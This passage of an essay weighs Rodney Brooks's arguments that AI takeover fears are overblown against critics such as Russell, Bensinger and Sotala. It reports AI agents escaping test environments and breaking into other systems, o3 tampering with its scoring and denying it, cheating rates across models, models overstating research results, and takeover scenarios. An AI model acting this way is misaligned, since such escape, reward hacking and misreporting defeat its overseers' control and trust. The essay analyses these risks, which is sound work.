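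The philosopher Susan Schneider had a related worry in *Artificial You* (2019), that someone who replaces enough of their brain with chips may not survive the process, even if whoever wakes up afterwards claims to be the same person. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake.

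The claim that people are machines helps Brooks here. If flesh is already machinery, replacing some of it with metal is no loss in itself, and nobody would think the man at the elevator less of a person because of his legs. But the claim doesn't establish which replacements would be a loss. Moravec could start from the same claim and welcome pure robots as humanity's successors. People who fear a takeover want to protect things such as their freedom to decide how to live, their attachments to each other and the existence of someone to enjoy them. Brooks would be right that little had gone wrong if modified people kept all this, but losing it would be bad even without a robot rebellion. He gave no argument that they would keep it, and told Salon that the ultimate result of the drift toward implants was "a little harder to predict".

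### Building robots one at a time

Brooks made his other argument, which does not depend on anyone having surgery, in the rest of his answer to Salon about *Westworld*. He expected engineers to build robots one after another over the next twenty to forty years, keeping the traits people liked and dropping the rest. "We're going to decide when we don't like uppity robots", he said, and engineers would then put controls in them. When the interviewer asked about a fiendish genius working alone, Brooks replied that this was like somebody building a 747 in his backyard.

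If this is right, the merger is unnecessary, because people who can reliably control their robots don't have to stay ahead of them. The two arguments can still support each other, since one could hold if the other fails.

Brooks returned to the idea in his 2017 essay, under the heading "Hollywood scenarios". He complained that films tend to change one thing about the world and leave everything else the same. In *Bicentennial Man* a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper, and in *Blade Runner* a detective calls an almost perfect artificial human from a pay phone. Brooks thought people who feared evil superintelligence made the same mistake. He expected somewhat less belligerent machines to come long before it, and grumpy, annoying and arrogant machines to come before those. By the time a superintelligence was possible, people would have had plenty of practice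 and would have changed both the machines and the world around them. He accepted that there might be challenges, but he did not expect them to be sudden or surprising.

Brooks was largely right about the lone genius. The most capable AI systems need enormous data centers, and Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise thought that advanced research would usually take investments large enough for outsiders to detect. But a large company did build the 747, and the present worry is mostly about large companies, which have the money and staff and compete with one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the economist James Miller's fear that each developer will take a risk because a rival would otherwise take it first. Software also differs from an airliner because anyone who obtains a copy can make more.

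The sequence from annoying to evil assumes that a robot with bad intentions would be unpleasant early on, but a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might be pleasant. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that such a system could behave well for as long as people were watching and hide its goals better than a human could. They added that people might come to depend on a system so heavily that they could no longer reset it.

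Beliefnet reported that Brooks endorsed Isaac Asimov's fictional law against robots injuring people or standing by while people get hurt. But he did not think anyone knew how to build a robot perceptive enough to obey it. A person who sees a car rushing toward a child knows to shout, but no computer of the time could recognize such a situation. He therefore wanted the first robots to be allowed to do only a few specific tasks. The AI industry has since sold general-purpose systems instead, because customers can use them for almost anything.

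The events of 2026 give Brooks's argument mixed support. Reuters noted in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. This fits Brooks's prediction in one respect, because the companies noticed and reported the bad behavior before it became a catastrophe. But the test environments were supposed to contain the agents, and they failed to do so.

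## Brooks's later arguments against fear of AI, and the replies

In his 2014 and 2017 essays against fear of AI, Brooks argued that dangerous AI was a very long way off. Merging with machines plays no part in these essays. Since he held that people are machines, he could hardly call artificial general intelligence impossible, and in 2017 he wrote that "of course this is possible in principle". But he thought that many pundits badly underestimated how far off it was, and he wondered whether people were clever enough to build it at all.

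This argument is less reassuring than Brooks's earlier claim that people would merge with their machines. If merging let people keep pace with machines, they might be safe however capable the machines became. If such machines are only a long way off, people are safe only until the machines arrive.

### Centuries away

In the 2014 essay, which Robohub republished, Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard, meaning roughly that it would have wants and act on them about as well as a lizard does. In his view, a malevolent AI would have to understand the world directly, have hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and understand people deeply enough to outwit them.

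Brooks judged how far AI was from meeting his three requirements partly by looking at his own products. He thought that the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot in use. When its sensors detect dirt rattling in the suction system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house. He also pointed out that people had built winged aircraft for more than a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped, but engineers first had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. Brooks thought each of his requirements was much harder than landing an aircraft on a branch, and that meeting them would most likely take centuries.

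He also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions made since 1950 about when AI would match people. Experts and amateurs had made similar predictions, and both tended to put the date 15 to 25 years in the future. Brooks concluded that no one knows when it will happen.

In a blog comment, Sotala found it curious that Brooks had said everyone was guessing and had then confidently put human-level AI too far off to worry about. If nobody knows when it will come, it might come late or soon. Rob Bensinger made the same point in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. A well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would soon build a flying machine, but no good reason to say it would take centuries, and the Wright brothers flew 53 years later.

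Brooks might answer that the bird on the branch is evidence of difficulty, not a guess. That is fair, but although the example shows that faster computers aren't enough to solve some problems, it doesn't show how many such problems would have to be solved to get from a Roomba to a dangerous AI.

### Danger without malice

Bensinger thought Brooks had also misread the people he was answering. They were worried about future AI, not the AI of 2014, and they did not all think AGI was close. Nick Bostrom, whose book had set off the debate, expected it later than the experts in a 2013 survey, whose median answer gave it an even chance by 2050. Bostrom wanted to start safety work early because safety usually lags behind capability. Bensinger wrote that learning AGI is 200 years away would be little consolation if safe AGI were 250 years away.

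MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a much shorter timescale. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Sotala's warning about confident forecasts also applies to them, though they hedged more than Brooks did.

Bensinger's most important objection was that a dangerous AI need not be malevolent. He quoted Stuart Russell, who had replied to Brooks and others that the concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A decision is high-quality here if it serves the objective the designers specified, and they may have specified it badly. Russell added that a capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, whatever its task, because both help it succeed.

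He also gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble. If a system can affect *n* things but its objective includes only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values to improve its score even slightly. For example, a car whose only objective is to reach the airport quickly would put pedestrians in any amount of danger to save a second. Bensinger's real example of harm without ill will was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of defective code in its trading algorithms.

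This removes the need for anything like hatred, but some of Brooks's other requirements remain. A system that pursued the wrong goal would still have to understand the world and people well enough to overcome their attempts to stop it. Bensinger and Russell showed that Brooks had been asking about the wrong kind of AI, but they left open how hard it was to build the kind they described.

### Newton's iPhone

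In his 2017 essay, Brooks directly addressed misaligned AI. He separated four predictions that people tended to conflate: AGI; the Singularity, in which AI becomes better than people at AI research and improves itself without limit; superhuman AI that does not share human values; and AI that comes to dislike people and decides to destroy them. He thought the last was even "wronger" than the third. He then described seven habits of thought that lead to bad predictions, including the Hollywood habit of imagining that one thing about the world changes while the rest stays the same.

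Another of these habits was imagining magic. Brooks pictured bringing Isaac Newton forward in time to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. It glows, plays church music and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton could not explain it, so he would not know its limits. He might suppose that it would work forever without recharging or could turn lead into gold. Brooks felt he met the same problem whenever he debated AGI. People told him he did not understand how powerful it would be, which he rightly said was not an argument.

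But Newton could also guess too low. Brooks asked whether Newton would realize that the phone could reach people anywhere in the world. People who don't understand a technology have reason to distrust claims that it will be safe as well as claims that it will be all-powerful, so the example supports Sotala's uncertainty better than Brooks's confidence.

Brooks's distinction between performance and competence has lasted better. When someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could only produce the caption. Current models can answer those questions, but Brooks's warning still applies, because what AI does well remains a poor guide to what else it can do.

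### Clever enough to know better

The usual example of misaligned AI is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Brooks thought no such program could exist, and he called the opposite view "just plain dumb". He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would also understand the problems it was causing for people.

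Brooks may well be right about what the machine would understand, but understanding a harm is different from avoiding it. A cigarette company can know exactly what its product does to its customers and sell it anyway. On Russell's account, a machine may predict every human objection perfectly, but if its objective gives those objections no weight, it will use the predictions only to get around them. Brooks didn't explain, as his argument required, why a machine that understood what people wanted would also pursue it.

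*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, provides some direct evidence. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes tampered with the scoring of its tasks. When asked ten times afterward whether the user had intended this, o3 answered no each time.

The security company Gray Swan measured cheating more broadly in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated:

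| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The top of the table might encourage someone who agrees with Brooks, because two of the most capable models rarely cheated. But capability alone does not explain the order. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 above Astra overall, yet Fable cheated about five times as often. Developers probably have to train models to work honestly separately from making them capable, which is roughly what Russell would expect. Cheating in a test is still far less serious than subverting society.

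Brooks also replied to people who wanted guarantees. He observed that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than we are and have desires of their own, without "a single theorem about horses". But horses are much worse at planning than people, and people ended up in control of the horses.

Brooks also called it a vain hope to prove mathematically that an AI system is aligned, because even large teams could not prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He was too pessimistic about software, since by 2009 engineers had proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required. But such a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody has one for human values, so his doubt about AI still looks sound.

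### Keeping score

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He did not expect an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, or a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also did not expect a robot that understood its own existence, or one that understood people as a six-year-old does, before 2050.

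Brooks's predictions about robots have held up well. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a July 2026 update, he counted two more forecasts as already safe, that no robot would be helping elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028 and that none would be routinely carrying packages from a van into a house. He regretted the first because he thought many people now in middle age would have nobody to look after them.

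Some of Brooks's scoring is generous. A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year can fail only if it happens early. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them "not wrong". He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what companies had promised, such as driverless taxis that get help from remote staff. But a test for early arrivals is the right one for AI risk, because his reassurance fails only if dangerous AI comes sooner than he said.

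The larger difficulty is that Brooks measures AI against lizards, mice, dogs and children, a natural scale for someone who spent decades building artificial creatures. A system that proves theorems but has no continuous life of its own may rank below a mouse on this scale, but its decisions could still be good enough to worry Russell.

Large language models surprised Brooks. He had predicted that AI's next big thing would appear between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published the key ideas. Both forecasts were correct, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admitted he had no idea it would be language models. Elsewhere he called their success "head spinning for most researchers, including me". In a 2025 Newsweek interview, *The Myth Buster*, he called the models "bullshitters" that do not know what is true and will need people to check them.

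Brooks has changed his recommendations more than his timetable. He now expects that developers will have to surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", most of it not yet invented, to prevent deployments that are annoying, dangerous or stupid. He was thinking mainly of models that make things up, as ChatGPT did when it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. But he accepts that useful AI can be dangerous without being malevolent and that its makers have not yet learned to contain it, which is closer to Bensinger's position than anything Brooks wrote in 2014.

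Companies may not wait for those mechanisms. Fortune (2026) reported Russell's view that the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

### Code and mathematics

Brooks was most wrong about programming. In 2017, he wrote that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student after a month of a first programming course. He used this to show how far AI was from improving itself. His description was reasonable at the time, but nine years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

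AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for years about how slow certain calculations must be. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

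Brooks acknowledged in January 2026 that coding assistants had made "real progress", but described coding as a narrow field. That description is odd in this context because writing and testing code is a large part of AI research, and AI that improves AI was one of the four predictions he set out to argue against.

So far, that prediction has not come true either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. This is a good example of performance without the competence we would expect to accompany it, since a person who could prove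 major theorems and write most of a laboratory's code would probably be a decent researcher too. But the result describes models at one moment, and the record of the one-page program is a reason not to assume that a current failure means a long delay.

Brooks would add that even a real breakthrough spreads slowly. He argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that research, hype, large-scale use and economic change happen at different speeds, and that people go wrong by jumping between them. He thought software typically takes 20 years or more to spread and reshaping the world's economy takes more than 50. When a reader suggested that AI might be faster, he called this the "this time is different" mistake.

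History supports Brooks on jobs. The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that radiology would be obsolete in five years, and radiologists are still at work. But more than a billion people now use AI, only four years after ChatGPT came out. An AI system can also do harm without first reshaping the economy. The agents that broke into other systems in 2026 escaped from test environments before anyone had deployed them widely.

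### Hands

Brooks's strongest arguments are about robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that companies could not teach humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. He described a film from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles and takes four times as long, although her sight is unaffected.

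Brooks acknowledged that learning from huge amounts of data had already worked for speech, images and language. But he argued that in each case engineers had first put the data into a suitable form, often with techniques they had developed for sending sound or pictures to other people. Speech recognition, for example, starts from sound that has already been split into bands of frequencies. Nobody has comparable ways to record, store and play back touch. One reader objected that skeptics had also thought machines could never master language from text alone, without experience of the things that words refer to. This is a strong objection, because Brooks agreed that language models had succeeded without such experience. But the same reader acknowledged that there is no supply of data on dexterity comparable to the text on the internet.

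Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American quoted this alongside a remark by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, that the gap was "a few-years-away problem". Brooks also advised people to stay three meters from any full-size walking robot. A robot twice as tall as another has about eight times the mass, so it needs about eight times the energy to keep its balance, and all of that energy can go into a metal leg when the robot falls.

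In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Brooks had complained at the start of the year that the humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work, and this looks like such work. But it was a proof of concept and does not show that anyone can make money from such a robot.

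Brooks wrote in 2014 that nobody was really trying to connect a broad understanding of the world to a robot, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. People are now trying. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A robot that failed 39 times in 100 would still be too unreliable to lift an elderly person out of bed.

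Robots' clumsiness is only a partial protection against an AI takeover. Brooks's own list of requirements allowed for "other tools" in place of hands, and an AI system can already act through computers, or by persuading and paying people. Hands would matter more after a takeover, because until robots can do the work, AI systems will depend on people to run power stations and repair data centers. A system that got rid of people would soon stop running, but it could still take control and keep them working.
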